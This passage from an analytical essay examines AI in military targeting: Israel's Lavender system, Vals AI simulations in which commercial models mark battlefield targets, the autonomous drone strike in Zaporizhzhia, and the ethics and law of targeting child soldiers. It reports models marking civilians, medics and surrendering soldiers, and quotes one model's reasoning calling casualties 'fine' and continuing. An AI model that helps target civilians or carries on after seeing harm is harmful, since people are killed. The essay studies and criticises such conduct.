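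A system of this kind learns which characteristics known militants share, then searches for other people who have them. Abraham's examples, taken from a book by the commander of an Israeli intelligence unit, include being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant and frequently changing phones or addresses. Civilians displaced by war also change addresses frequently. The officers said the people Lavender wrongly marked included police and civil defence workers, relatives of militants, people who shared a militant's name and nickname, and people using a phone that a militant had once owned.

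The officers said that, about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred of Lavender's marks by hand and found that about 90% were correct. The army then approved the system for wide use. In the hypothetical district, only 32% of marks were correct. If the 90% rate held for the entire list, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 people.

The accuracy figure may not have held. One officer told Abraham that the army attacked at a lower threshold on days without enough high-scoring targets. A lower threshold adds people against whom the evidence is weaker, so the share of people correctly marked as militants would probably fall. The figure also depends on whom the checkers counted as a militant. If they included police officers who worked for the Hamas government but had no combat role, they would have counted some civilians as correctly marked militants.

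One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target Lavender marked before approving a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. Two officers said that early in the war the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a low-ranking militant, and on several occasions more than 100 in a strike on a senior commander. Many of these strikes hit people in their homes at night, when their families were there.

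If, as the reported limits imply, 15 civilian deaths are acceptable for killing one low-ranking militant, each civilian death counts for at most a fifteenth as much as killing the militant. Under the threshold rule, setting *B* = 15 and *C* = 1 gives a certainty threshold, *C*/(*B* + *C*), of about 6%, so a strike would be worthwhile even if the person targeted were almost certainly a civilian. Nobody has reported that the army reasoned this way, and the law treats attacking a civilian by mistake and harming one incidentally as separate questions. But if both were weighed on the same scale, a high tolerance for incidental deaths would remove most of the need for certainty about the target.

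The Israeli army rejects Abraham's account. It told the Guardian that it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives, and it described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, according to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*. Both sides accept that Lavender exists and has a role in intelligence work, but they disagree about whether it identifies people as militants. The claims about the scores, the error rate, the review time and the permitted deaths come only from anonymous officers.

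Human Rights Watch's *Addressing artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2026) also says that the organisation has documented Israel's use of automated tools in Gaza, including some that use AI. According to Arab News, Israeli analysts could produce up to 100 targets a day with such systems, whereas they had previously produced about 50 per year. At that speed, even an unchanged error rate would lead to many more mistaken targets.

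More data could correct some of the errors that Abraham's sources described. If the system had a record of when a phone changed hands, it could stop attributing the old owner's contacts to the new one. But whether a police officer's job makes him a fighter depends on a legal rule and on his duties, so more data about his movements would not settle it.

Software can also create a false record while processing intelligence. In an interview with Democracy Now!, the AI researcher Heidy Khlaaf described an Associated Press investigation into Israel's use of language models to translate intercepted Arabic. She said a model translated a word for "payment" as "payload", which put people on a target list. A better translation model might have avoided this error, and a person who knew Arabic might have caught it by listening to the original.

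### Recognising vehicles, medics and children

Few measurements of how well military systems recognise targets are public. Bloomberg reported in February 2024 that Maven correctly identified a tank about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for soldiers in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, and that its rate fell below 30% in snow. These figures are more than two years old, and developers have changed the system since. They also concern tanks, which are much easier to tell from civilian objects than most fighters are from civilians. The percentages don't separate tanks that Maven missed from harmless vehicles it misidentified as tanks, and only the second kind of error would indicate the danger to civilians.

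*Testing the Limits* (Opinio Juris, 2026) reports that the US military has used machine vision in targeting since 2021 and more recently used language models to identify and prioritise targets in Iran. It argues that the military has adopted these models much faster than anyone has been able to test them for real-world use.

In its drone test, Vals AI examined whether commercial models would pick out battlefield targets. The researchers built a 3D scene of a fictional battlefield in eastern Ukraine, with trenches, villages, armoured vehicles, soldiers, civilians, journalists, ambulances and medics. They saved frames from almost 200 camera positions to imitate the views of drones that dive into a target, drop bombs or only observe. In nearly 400 simulations, they asked the models to find military targets.

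Kimi K3.1 Pro marked at least one target in 79% of responses, Claude Fable 5.2 in 73% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 71%. These percentages include correct marks on tanks and soldiers, so they don't measure how often the models marked civilians. The evidence about civilians comes mainly from examples. In the test frames that NDTV describes, Opus 5.5 marked 14 different civilians in one scene, as well as ambulances and medics. Some models also marked surrendering soldiers. Vals AI says that models often made such errors, but gives no rate in its summary.

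Better recognition might well prevent a model from confusing an ambulance with an army truck. Both may be large, muddy and parked beside soldiers, but a sharper image would show the ambulance's markings unless mud covered them. Someone could also have painted false markings on a truck to deceive the enemy. Medics are harder to identify because many belong to the armed forces and wear the same uniform as the soldiers they treat. The model has to recognise their protected role, which may be visible only from an armband or from what they are doing.

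Distinguishing children from adults is a similar problem. In 2024, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested six programs that estimate age from photographs of faces. The average error on visa photographs was about three years, down from more than four a decade earlier. Errors were almost always larger for female faces than for male ones. A program that overestimates age by three years would classify a 15-year-old as an adult.

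A drone's images would usually be worse evidence of age than a visa photograph. They may show a person from above, at a distance, with a helmet or scarf hiding the face. Programs that estimate age from such images would probably make larger errors, but a test on posed photographs can't show how much larger. Height and proportions may be enough to identify a small child, but they are less useful for a teenager who is as tall as the adults beside him.

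Better cameras and training on suitable footage could reduce these errors, but some occur because some 15-year-olds look older than some 20-year-olds. A system could report that a fighter might be a child and pass the case to a person. An autonomous weapon would need instructions for what to do when its estimate was uncertain.

### The drone in Zaporizhzhia

The drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 arrived with about five others, according to Hindustan Times, which draws on the New York Times investigation. Operators had launched them towards a petrol station 14 kilometres from the front. The drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. Investigators found Nvidia Jetson Orins, which are small consumer computers, inside two of them. The computers were unencrypted, so specialists could read the terrain images they used for navigation and the code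 specifying what they were trained to attack.

Kateryna Bondar of CSIS told the New York Times that this was the first documented case of a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting killing civilians. Published accounts differ on what the drone hit. Help Net Security's *The world must establish red lines for autonomous AI weapons* (2026) says it struck the petrol station. A more detailed account in Hindustan Times says it missed, hit the wall of an apartment building and exploded near people sheltering there. A 19-year-old student and two men, aged 41 and 48, died of their injuries.

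If the second account is right, the software selected an object as its target, probably the propane tanks, rather than any of the three people, and the drone missed and killed people nearby. The episode is therefore strong evidence that weapons now select targets without an operator's approval, but weak evidence that they mistake civilians for fighters. People also made the most important decision, which was to send armed drones to a petrol station in a city.

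Correctly identifying a propane tank does not establish that anyone may attack it. The station might have been a military objective if it supplied the Russian army's opponents with fuel, but an image of its tanks could not show who its customers were. The software also could not have taken account of civilians sheltering nearby unless they were in view and its developers had trained it to look for people and call off the attack. Better guidance might have prevented the miss, but it would not have provided any of this information.

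If the operators knew that the station served only civilians, the strike was not a recognition failure. Help Net Security considers deliberate use against civilians the gravest danger of such weapons. More accurate recognition would make a weapon better at that kind of attack.

### When the consequences are visible

Another Vals AI test shows how a system can contribute to an unlawful strike without misidentifying anything. Models reported whether people were visible in images from an observer drone. If a model reported people, it next saw the same place after a simulated strike, with craters and people lying motionless. In one version, models also chose where to send the drone next.

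A model could answer its question correctly and still help kill civilians, because a visible person is not always a lawful target. In one run, simulated explosives struck two small children and four adults, who were civilians or soldiers giving themselves up, after Claude Opus 5.5 had helped to identify them. The model then stopped, writing that its answers seemed to be "serving as the confirmation step before strikes on people".

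Later images supplied some of the missing context, but the models responded differently. GPT-6 Astra stopped at the seventh round and GPT-6.1 Sol at the ninth, while Opus 5.5 continued until the 18th, according to Albeu. Five models completed all of the more than 30 rounds. In the version that let models direct the drone, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon began sending it only to places without people.

In at least one case, a model noted the harm and continued. Vals AI quotes the written reasoning of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which describes a scene with casualties and adds "that's fine, just report". A clearer picture of the bodies would not have changed this response. The developer would have to train the model to treat evidence of harm as a reason to stop, or the weapon's designers would have to build in that rule.

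A model may also mark a surrendering soldier as a target. It may correctly recognise him as a soldier and even detect his raised hands, but still mark him because it was instructed to mark soldiers. Training it to recognise surrender would help when the gesture is clear, but not when the drone's camera shows only his back or when its makers had no agreed signal to use as a standard.

The developers that responded agreed that their models should not be used in this way, but Anthropic disputed how much the tests show. It said the tests assess Claude's image recognition, not its performance in a real military operation. It also said that the examples clearly broke its rules, that it bans users who do this, and that current frontier AI is not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons. OpenAI said its rules prohibit the uses Vals AI simulated. Both companies said they were developing more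 safeguards. Google said its models are not designed or intended for these purposes. xAI and DeepSeek did not reply to Bloomberg.

Vals AI acknowledges that it did not measure how accurately the models would identify targets in a deployed weapon, or whether their choices would be legal. The models did not decide whether to strike, and the simulations omitted legal checks and human review. The researchers also could not test the versions made for government, which the Pentagon can access. Vals AI says general-purpose models are currently too slow and demanding for live targeting on a small drone. The more immediate concern is that someone could use them to label large amounts of battlefield footage, then train a smaller system on the labels. If a model had labelled ambulances as military vehicles, the smaller system could learn to attack ambulances.

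### Choosing a civilian target

Toby Drinkall's October 2025 study, *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, also focuses more on which targets language models choose as military decision-makers than on whether they recognise civilians. The models acted as agents in 90 multi-turn crisis simulations. Drinkall used a Civilian Target Rate to measure how often they chose civilian targets, and a Dual-use Target Rate for objects with both civilian and military uses. His other measures track the average and highest levels of civilian harm a model would accept.

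All three models, which included OpenAI's GPT-4o and a version of Google's Gemini, chose some civilian targets. Developers have since released several newer generations of models, so the results don't show how current ones would behave. The test also used a simulated conflict, and a model may respond differently in a real command system.

The study is still useful because it separates choosing a target from identifying it. A model that selects a civilian power station from a description has not misidentified it. More accurate sensors would improve the description, but the choice to attack would depend on the model's training, its instructions and how much weight they give to sparing civilians.

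## May a child soldier be killed, and what would a machine have to know?

Deciding whether to attack can be hard even when the target is correctly identified. Early in the war in Afghanistan, Paul Scharre was on a mountaintop near the Pakistani border with a US Army Ranger sniper team, looking for Taliban fighters. At sunrise the team found it was less hidden than it had hoped. A girl of about five or six came out with a couple of goats, walked in a long circle around the soldiers, watching them, and left. The soldiers heard a radio chirp and later realised that she had been reporting on them. Taliban fighters soon arrived, the gunfight brought out the whole village, and the team eventually had to leave.

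Scharre, who later worked on autonomous weapons at the Pentagon, tells this story in Carnegie Council's *Army of None* (2018). He says the soldiers later discussed what to do in a similar situation, such as seizing the person and searching for a radio, but nobody suggested shooting the girl. He thinks shooting her would have been legal, because scouting for the enemy made her a participant in the fighting. He also thinks it would have been wrong, because she didn't know any better and had no wish to be part of the war. He concludes that a machine programmed to comply with the laws of war would have killed her.

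Stanford News (2019) reports another version, in which the team soon realised what she was doing. Both versions come from Scharre, so the second doesn't corroborate the first. The difference matters because, if the soldiers understood what the radio meant only after she had left, they never had to choose between shooting a known scout and letting her go.

Scharre's conclusion about the machine is too strong. The law permits but doesn't require attacks on people who participate in hostilities, so a weapon that never fired at anyone would comply with it. A machine would have killed the girl only if its designers had programmed it to attack everyone the law allowed. That is a natural way to design a weapon, but the girl's story is a good reason to avoid it.

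Restraint towards children can also lead to harm. According to the National Army Museum, on 25 August 2000, 11 soldiers of the Royal Irish Regiment and one Sierra Leonean soldier drove into the territory of the West Side Boys, an armed gang in Sierra Leone, which surrounded them and forced them to surrender. Singer (2001), in *Caution*, says the gang consisted mainly of children, and that it captured the soldiers because their commander was unwilling to fire on "children armed with AKs". Sixteen days later, British troops stormed the gang's camp to free the remaining hostages. Singer gives estimates of 25 to 150 enemy dead. The Independent puts the number at 25, including women and child soldiers, and says that one British soldier also died.

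Other accounts explain the capture differently. Sengupta (2000), in *Commander of captured troops to be disciplined*, reports that an army inquiry blamed Major Alan Marshall for a "grave mistake" after he led his men into a village that the gang held. Defence sources in The Irish Times' *UK commander to be reprimanded* said that he had believed only civilians lived there, and that he tried to resist and was badly beaten. Marshall might have resisted and still refused to shoot children, so Singer could be right, but the evidence for the capture is much better than for Singer's explanation of it. If he is right, sparing the children in August led to a battle in September in which some of them died.

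### What the law allows

International law forbids armed forces and armed groups to recruit children under 15, and some treaties set the limit at 18. Courts have begun to punish recruiters. Bosch's *Targeting and prosecuting ‘under-aged’ child soldiers in international armed conflicts* describes two cases from 2012. The International Criminal Court convicted the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga of enlisting, conscripting and using children under 15. The Special Court for Sierra Leone sentenced Charles Taylor, a former head of state, to 50 years in prison for crimes that included the same offence.

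The treaties also protect children after capture, but contain almost no rules about them while they are fighting. An article that the Royal Society of Canada republished from an international law blog notes this gap and argues that the ordinary rules apply. Under those rules, a child can be a fighter, whom the enemy may attack at any time, or a civilian who is directly participating in hostilities. On the ICRC's interpretation, participation requires an act that is likely to harm one side, causes the harm directly, and is part of the conflict.

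Age is not among these criteria. The ICRC's guidance accepts that even children too young for lawful recruitment may lose their protection from attack. The US Law of War Manual of 2015 states that direct participation does not depend on age. Singer complained in 2001 that nobody had developed doctrine for the dilemmas that child soldiers create. The manual's statement allows US forces to attack a child who fights, but it gives no guidance on how to fight one.

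Bosch thinks most children recruited by armed groups in international conflicts remain civilians, because they are unlikely to meet the requirements for combatant status. Civilian status gives them little protection, since opposing soldiers may still attack them while they are taking part in the fighting and, unlike lawful combatants, the children can be prosecuted for having fought.

### Proposals for a stricter rule

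Three legal scholars have proposed giving child soldiers more protection. Mégret, in *Targeting Child Soldiers*, asks readers to imagine a commander who bombs a training camp full of children in uniform. The ordinary rules would permit it, and Mégret notes that Sri Lanka's air force was accused of doing this in 2006. He finds it hard to accept that the law makes recruiting these children a crime but permits killing them. He would treat them like medics or civilians, who may be attacked only if, and to the extent that, they take part in hostilities.

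Mégret acknowledges that no body of state practice supports this rule and that it might seem unfair, since an armed group would get fighters who can attack like combatants but have some of the protection of civilians. A group could even keep its children in reserve, knowing that the enemy could not strike them until they fought. He replies that one side's crimes do not release the other from its duties.

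The article republished by the Royal Society of Canada accepts that children can sometimes be full combatants. But it suggests that being a child should create doubt about whether someone is a lawful target, so attackers would need clearer evidence than for an adult. An adult fighter in uniform who runs from a battle may be regrouping, but a child who does the same should more readily be seen as leaving the fight. Attackers should also use the least harmful means that would work, which might mean wounding or capturing the child.

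Pack (2016), in *Targeting Child Soldiers*, agrees that current law lets soldiers target children in the same way as adults. He considers Mégret's reform problematic and proposes letting soldiers target children under 12 only in self-defence.

The proposals give different answers in the three cases below. The second and third come from the Royal Society of Canada's article, and the table assumes the child in each is 11.

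| Rule | Girl of five scouting by radio | Child in uniform asleep beside a gun | Child charging and firing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual reading | May attack | May attack | May attack |
| Mégret | May attack while she scouts | May not attack | May attack |
| Royal Society of Canada article | Only with clear evidence and no gentler means | Only for a clear advantage and with no gentler means | May attack |
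| Pack | Only in self-defence | Only in self-defence | May attack in self-defence |

Mégret's rule gives the girl with the goats no extra protection, because the law already treats her as a civilian who is participating. Pack's rule would probably protect her, unless self-defence covers killing a scout whose report may bring an attack later. But his rule makes protection depend on whether a child is 11 or 12, and attackers often won't be able to tell. Mégret assumes that attackers know, in at least some cases, that the fighters are under age.

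### A threat without responsibility

On the orthodox account, child soldiers are legitimate targets because, like adult soldiers, they pose a threat. McMahan's *Child Soldiers* (2006) examines their status on the revisionist account, which requires that a legitimate target be responsible for an unjust threat. The paper discusses only children who fight for an unjust cause, because McMahan thinks nobody could justify fighting them if their cause were just.

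McMahan begins with a case in which a poisoner drugs a man's drink. The drug takes away the man's self-control and makes him obey any instruction, and the poisoner tells him to kill an innocent woman. Once the man sets out to do it, the poisoner can no longer stop him. McMahan stipulates that the woman can save herself by killing either of them. He expects almost everyone to say that she should kill the poisoner, who is responsible for the threat, even though the drugged man poses it. Responsibility for a threat can therefore make someone liable to attack even if someone else is carrying it out.

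McMahan also claims, more controversially, that the drugged man is not liable at all. He compares the man to an innocent bystander whom the woman could kill to save herself. Most people believe that she must not kill the bystander. Neither man chose his position, and the only difference is that one is in the path of the threat while the other is in the path of an escape from it. McMahan doesn't see how that difference could make the drugged man lose his right to live.

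McMahan rejects two arguments for allowing the woman to kill the drugged man. The first is that he is about to violate her rights. McMahan answers that only a responsible agent can violate a right, so the man can't violate hers any more than a charging tiger could. The second is that she may put her own life before a stranger's. McMahan thinks this is true when she is choosing whom to rescue, but if it also justified killing, it would allow her to kill the bystander.

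He admits that he shares the common intuition that the woman may kill the drugged man if she has to. His conclusion contradicts this intuition, and he decides that the intuition must be mistaken. Someone could just as reasonably trust the intuition that she may defend herself more than the claim that being in the path of the threat makes no moral difference. The argument shows that a difference between the two men is hard to explain, which doesn't prove that there is none.

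Even if McMahan is right, killing the drugged man may sometimes be justified. But the man would still have his right not to be attacked, so killing him, like killing a bystander, would have to avert a much greater evil.

### How responsible are child soldiers?

McMahan then describes a hypothetical child soldier whose history, he says, is not unusual. Armed men force an eight-year-old boy to kill his best friend in front of their village by threatening to kill him or his parents. They abduct him, then brutalise and train him for several years. When he is 11 or 12, they give him a rifle and drugs that dull his fear and conscience, and send him to fight. If he no longer has the moral resources to refuse, he resembles the drugged man. Soldiers could then justify killing him only as a lesser evil, and a commander might have to order them to fight in a way that would predictably get more of them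 killed.

McMahan doubts that many child soldiers are like this. Parents hold even quite young children partly responsible for what they do, and react differently when a child torments a cat than when a dog does. The legal category also includes 17-year-olds, who differ little in moral capacity from the 19-year-olds in regular armies. He concludes that most child soldiers have some responsibility, although youth and the conditions in which they fight diminish it.

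Sutherland (2023), in *The Spectrum of Liability to Defensive Harm*, reaches a similar view with more evidence. She cites research in which preschool children distinguished moral rules from social ones. In some conflicts, more than half of the child soldiers enlisted rather than were abducted, although a hungry child who enlists may have had few alternatives. She also notes that under-18s made up 22.1% of recruits to the UK's armed forces in 2020, and few people would say that none of them were responsible for their actions.

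Sutherland also notes that former child soldiers often feel guilty. She quotes Norman Okello, whom the Lord's Resistance Army in Uganda made into a fighter, on how killing for the first time turned him from innocent to guilty. She draws on Thomason (2016), who argues in *Guilt and Child Soldiers* that such guilt is intelligible and appropriate. But Thomason thinks the guilt comes from children's attempts to come to terms with motives that they themselves find morally ambiguous, and she doesn't interpret it as self-censure. She thinks it can help them recommit to morality and forgive themselves. This makes guilt weaker evidence of responsibility than Sutherland suggests. A careful driver who kills a pedestrian in an unavoidable accident may also feel dreadful guilt without being to blame.

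McMahan thinks that if responsibility comes in degrees, liability can too. The degree of liability then affects proportionality, which here means weighing the harm soldiers inflict on an attacker against the harm they prevent. A goal important enough to justify killing a fully responsible fighter may not justify killing a child, though it may justify a lesser injury. Soldiers may also have to accept risks to spare a child that they would have no reason to accept for an adult.

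### Justice or mercy?

McMahan raises an objection to his own proposal. Suppose someone takes a drug expecting a pleasant high, but it makes him hallucinate and attack a stranger. His mistake was small and easy to make. Still, if one of them has to die, McMahan thinks it should be the attacker, because he is slightly responsible for the situation and the stranger is not responsible at all. When the harm can't be divided, even a small difference in responsibility can decide who should bear it.

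The same would apply to child soldiers who are even minimally responsible. If soldiers with a just cause must either kill them or die, justice doesn't require the soldiers to sacrifice themselves, even if surviving means killing more children than there are soldiers. McMahan calls this a harsh doctrine. He still believes soldiers have reason to hold back, because these children have hardly had a chance at life and adults have already wronged them terribly. But he thinks that in such cases the reason is one of mercy, which may not amount to a requirement, and he calls his conclusion inconclusive.

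Sutherland argues that restraint is a matter of justice. She first considers the idea that limited responsibility caps the harm someone is liable to suffer. The philosopher Saba Bazargan calculates this cap by multiplying the harm an attacker threatens by the attacker's degree of responsibility. A child with little responsibility might then be liable to a broken leg but not to death, and breaking the child's leg might not stop the attack. Bazargan allows defenders to exceed the cap if killing is the lesser evil. Sutherland objects that liability then plays no part in justifying the killing, because the appeal to the lesser evil justifies it alone.

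Sutherland proposes instead that the limit should mark the point at which defenders must start to make sacrifices to protect the attacker from further harm. In an example she takes from Robert Nozick, a person falls through no fault of their own towards someone trapped at the bottom of a well, who can survive by vaporising the falling person with a ray gun. She thinks that if the trapped person could save both lives by catching the other, but would break an arm doing so, they would have to make the catch.

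She then applies this idea to a child soldier pointing a gun at an adult soldier. The adult can shoot, probably killing the child at no risk to himself, or wrestle the child to the ground with a moderate risk of injury. Sutherland believes he must wrestle the child. If the attacker were a fully responsible adult, wrestling him would be merciful, but nobody could blame the soldier for shooting. She takes our blaming him for shooting the child as evidence of a duty, but adds that other considerations in war may override it.

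In her reply, Sutherland accepts that the soldier may kill the child if the only alternative is being killed. But she denies that this makes liability all or nothing, because it is the situation that limits the outcomes to two. When capture becomes possible, the child's limited liability affects how much the soldier must risk to capture the child.

Sutherland and McMahan disagree less than this suggests. McMahan says that if the harm could be shared, the innocent person might have to accept a non-lethal injury to avoid killing the attacker, so he could agree that the soldier has to risk a broken arm. The harder cases involve a small risk of death. If disarming a child instead of shooting carried a 1% risk of death for the soldier, an army that did this 100 times would expect to lose one soldier while sparing up to 100 children. McMahan denies that justice could require even one soldier to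 let himself be killed to spare a child. But accepting a 1% risk is different from letting oneself be killed, and he believes soldiers should often accept more risk when fighting children. His argument leaves the 1% case open. Sutherland's gives a reason to accept the risk, although she doesn't say how large it may be.

Her position is weaker when the child has no responsibility at all. She says that a soldier who would otherwise die may kill even such a child, because the child is still more responsible for the threat than the soldier is. But the child can't be more responsible if neither is responsible, so she would need another justification, presumably that killing the child is the lesser evil.

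A practical objection is that soldiers can't tell how responsible a particular child is. McMahan mentions practicality only briefly, and Sutherland reconstructs the objection for him. She answers that soldiers can use rules of thumb, because they know youth usually reduces responsibility and may have intelligence on how an armed group treats its recruits. This seems adequate for rules of engagement, but soldiers following such rules would treat an abducted child and a volunteer of the same age alike.

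### Liability without responsibility

In *Duty and Liability*, Tadros questions the link between responsibility and liability on which both arguments depend. He thinks people can be liable to a harm because they have an enforceable duty to bear it, even if they have done nothing to lose a right. In his example, the only way to save a drowning child is to push an unconscious man into the pond. The man would lose a finger but be otherwise unharmed. Tadros believes the man would have a duty to accept this loss if he were awake, so he has no right against it while unconscious.

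Tadros mentions child soldiers who aren't responsible for the threats they pose, but doesn't work out their case. His account could at least explain why soldiers may tackle or injure one without wronging the child. If a stranger should give up a finger to save a life, a person whose own body is about to kill someone should probably accept at least as much harm to prevent it. Tadros thinks causing a threat, even innocently, can increase someone's duty to avert it.

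It is harder to show from this that the boy is liable to be killed. Tadros thinks people sometimes have a duty to die for others, for example when a fair lottery selects one of five people to delay a man-eating tiger so that the rest can escape. No fair procedure selected the abducted boy. Tadros also allows that it may be permissible to kill someone to eliminate a threat they pose, even if they have no such duty, because this doesn't use them as a means. If so, the soldier may be justified in shooting the boy, but would still infringe his right to live.

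### What a system would have to establish

To apply these arguments, a weapon would need information about the child and the surroundings, and sensors could supply only some of it.

| What matters | What sensors could show |
|---|---|
| Age | An estimate from face, height and proportions |
| Abduction, threats or other coercion | Almost nothing |
| Drugs | Perhaps erratic movement, which has many other causes |
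| The threat at this moment | Often a good deal, from weapons, movement and gunfire |
| Ways to disarm the child or withdraw | Distances, cover and routes, but not whether the child would obey a warning |
| Whether the child's side has a just cause | Nothing |

Even a person who captured the child might not be able to find out their age. Bosch notes that armed groups often keep no records of their recruits' ages or falsify them, and that many births in countries at war go unregistered, so some children don't know how old they are. The tests on visa photographs suggest that an age estimate from a drone would often be several years out. Someone who wanted a weapon to follow Pack's rule could build in a margin, for instance by having it treat everyone who looked under 18 as under 12. It would then also spare many older teenagers and some adults.

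Intelligence can provide some of the missing information about coercion. If officers know that a group abducts and drugs most of its recruits, they can enter that into the system before the attack. The system could still only estimate whether the particular boy in view had been coerced.

The present threat is the easiest item for sensors to detect, but a child's part in it can be hard to see. Bosch quotes the retired general Roméo Dallaire, who described one of his patrols preparing to move about 100 people from a village whose other inhabitants had been massacred. About 30 boys, some as young as nine, opened fire on the soldiers and the people they were protecting. Other boys then fired from the opposite side, using about 20 girls of similar ages, some of them pregnant, as human shields. A system could probably locate the gunfire, but it would also have to recognise that the girls were not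 attacking, although they had arrived with the attackers.

McMahan's argument from killing or being killed depends on an innocent person's life being at stake. Unlike a soldier, a robot has no life to lose. If a child fired only at the robot, it could wait, retreat or try to disarm the child, and its owners would at worst lose some equipment. This advantage over a soldier disappears when the machine is protecting people. It also depends on the machine's other options, and an armed drone that can only strike or hold fire can't disarm a child.

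### Graded liability in numbers

A system could use a degree of liability if people supplied it. The earlier rule was to strike only if *p*, the probability that someone is a fighter, exceeds *C*/(*B* + *C*), where *B* is the gain from striking a fighter and *C* is the moral harm of killing a civilian. With *B* = 1 and *C* = 9, the threshold was 0.9. That rule assumed that killing a fighter does no moral harm, which is roughly how the orthodox account treats killing adult fighters.

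Let *k* be a fighter's degree of liability, from 0 (none) to 1 (full). The loss from killing a confirmed fighter is then (1 − *k*)*C*. For a fully liable adult this is zero, so any gain justifies the killing. For a child with half liability, it is 4.5 when *C* is 9. Killing the child is justified only if removing the threat is worth more than 4.5 times the gain from hitting an ordinary fighter.

This resembles Bazargan's view, since liability accounts for half of the harm and the other half has to be justified as a lesser evil. It also suggests an answer to Sutherland's objection that liability becomes redundant on that view, because without any liability the threat would have to be worth more than 9.

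Uncertainty about age fits in easily. If *q* is the chance that a confirmed fighter is a child with half liability, the expected cost of killing them is 4.5*q*. With *B* = 1, the system should hold fire when *q* is above about 22%. If it is also unsure whether the person is a fighter at all, the rule becomes:

*p* > *C*/(*B* + *C* − 4.5*q*)

With *B* = 2 and a 30% chance that the fighter is a child, the threshold rises from about 0.82 to 0.93. Evidence good enough to justify attacking someone who is clearly an adult may therefore be insufficient for someone who might be 14.

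The same numbers can represent Sutherland's case of the soldier and the armed child. If capture would end the threat as surely as killing, capture is better whenever the added risk to the soldier has a weight of less than 4.5. For a fully liable adult, killing is better if capture adds any risk. But if capture added no risk, killing and capturing the adult would come out equal, although no account of liability permits unnecessary killing. Giving an adult's death even a small weight would correct this.

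The calculation departs from McMahan when there are several children. Suppose that saving a soldier's life is worth 9, the same as sparing a civilian, and that each child is half liable, so killing one counts as a harm of 4.5. Killing one child to save the soldier is then justified. Killing two does 9 of harm and breaks even, while killing three does 13.5, so the system would let the soldier die. Adding up the harms this way assumes that McMahan is wrong to think that if the children are even slightly responsible and the soldier is not, justice doesn't require the soldier to give up his life, even when the children outnumber those they would kill.

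Neither McMahan nor Sutherland says what number a particular child's liability should be given. Sutherland's argument supports ranking the abducted 11-year-old as less liable than the 17-year-old volunteer, but an optimiser needs a figure for each. For a threat worth 5, a liability of 0.5 would justify killing the child because the cost is 4.5, but a liability of 0.4 would not because the cost is 5.4. Like *B* and *C*, the figure is a moral choice, and whoever configured the system would probably have to make it before knowing anything about the child.

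## How much evidence, and of what kind, makes it permissible to kill?

A fighter's degree of liability matters only once soldiers know whom they are aiming at, and in war they often can't be sure. When attackers doubt whether someone is a civilian, Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that protects civilians in war, requires them to treat that person as one. It has a similar rule for objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses and schools.

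The treaty doesn't specify how much doubt triggers the rule. If the slightest doubt were enough, soldiers could attack almost nobody, since even a man in enemy uniform might be a medic whose armband they can't see. When Britain ratified the treaty in 1998, it declared that it would apply the rule only where substantial doubt remained after a commander's assessment. It added that the rule did not override a commander's duty to protect his own troops.

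The US never ratified the treaty, and for years it denied having any such duty. Its 2015 Law of War Manual quoted the treaty's rules on doubt and then asserted that customary law, which binds states whether or not they sign treaties, contains no presumption of civilian status. An essay in the Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023), a series from the US Military Academy at West Point, recounts this history. Another Lieber Institute essay quotes the concern in the manual that a presumption would probably put civilians at greater risk. The reasoning seems to be that fighters gain more by dressing as civilians if their enemy must, when in doubt, treat anyone in civilian clothes as a civilian.

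In 2023 the Pentagon changed its position. Its revised manual tells commanders to presume that people are protected "unless the information available at the time indicates" that they are lawful targets. A third Lieber Institute essay ranks this among the most notable changes to the manual. The Pentagon described the presumption as a legal duty, but said commanders could still act quickly on good-faith assessments. Michael Schmitt, a scholar of the law of war, welcomed that qualification in his own Lieber Institute essay. He thinks some doubt does not always rule out an attack.

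The word "indicates" does little to settle the dispute. In the hypothetical district used earlier, a mark from the targeting system does indicate that someone is a fighter, but a commander who took any mark as enough to overturn the presumption would attack about two civilians for every fighter.

### Reasonable certainty and near certainty

The rules of engagement card that US troops carried in Iraq in 2003 required "reasonable certainty" that a target was a legitimate military target. President Obama's 2013 rules for strikes outside active war zones required "near certainty" both that the intended target was present and that the strike would not hurt civilians.

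The US later lowered the first of these requirements to reasonable certainty. Just Security's *“Reasonable Certainty” vs “Near Certainty” in Military Targeting* argues that this change could not in itself raise a problem under the law of armed conflict. The requirement concerned whether a particular wanted man was present, not whether he was a lawful target. If everyone in a group is a fighter, the law doesn't forbid attacking the group even when the wanted man is probably somewhere else. An official who reports near certainty may therefore be nearly certain of a man's identity but much less certain that he is a lawful target.

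The second requirement also had exceptions. The New York Times reported in 2021 that Trump-era rules for some countries still required near certainty that a strike would not kill women or children, but only reasonable certainty that it would not kill civilian men. Civilian men had the same legal protection as other civilians, but the rules exposed them to a higher risk of being killed by mistake.

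Neither phrase has an agreed numerical value, and lawyers may see this as an advantage. *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation* notes that targeting decisions must meet the standard of a "reasonable commander", which leaves commanders a lot of discretion, and argues that the use of AI is changing the law itself. This could happen because software can't apply "reasonable certainty" until someone enters a figure such as 0.9 or 0.99, and everyone who uses the system then applies the same figure.

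In *Duty and Doubt*, the philosopher Seth Lazar suggests that the relevant probabilities are those a person would assign after doing the research that morality requires, although he worries that this may be circular. If he is right, the confidence of the staff who approved the Minab school strike didn't justify it, because they could have checked the satellite images.

### Should the standard move with the stakes?

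Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the law of targeting*, question treating the required certainty as one fixed threshold. Two cases show why the threshold might need to vary. Suppose a car accelerates towards a crowded checkpoint, and the sentry has a 60% chance of being right that the driver is a bomber. Many people would let him fire. Now suppose a drone has been following a man along an empty road and could keep following him all afternoon. Hardly anyone would let the drone's operator kill him with the same 60% chance of being right.

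The threshold formula also treats the two cases differently, but it lowers the standard sharply when the stakes are high. If a civilian's death again counts nine times as heavily as hitting a fighter, and the bomber would kill nine people, then stopping him is worth 82 (81 for the lives and 1 for the fighter), and the threshold falls to about 10%. At that level, ten such drivers would include one bomber on average, so sentries who shot all ten would kill nine innocent drivers to save nine people at the checkpoint.

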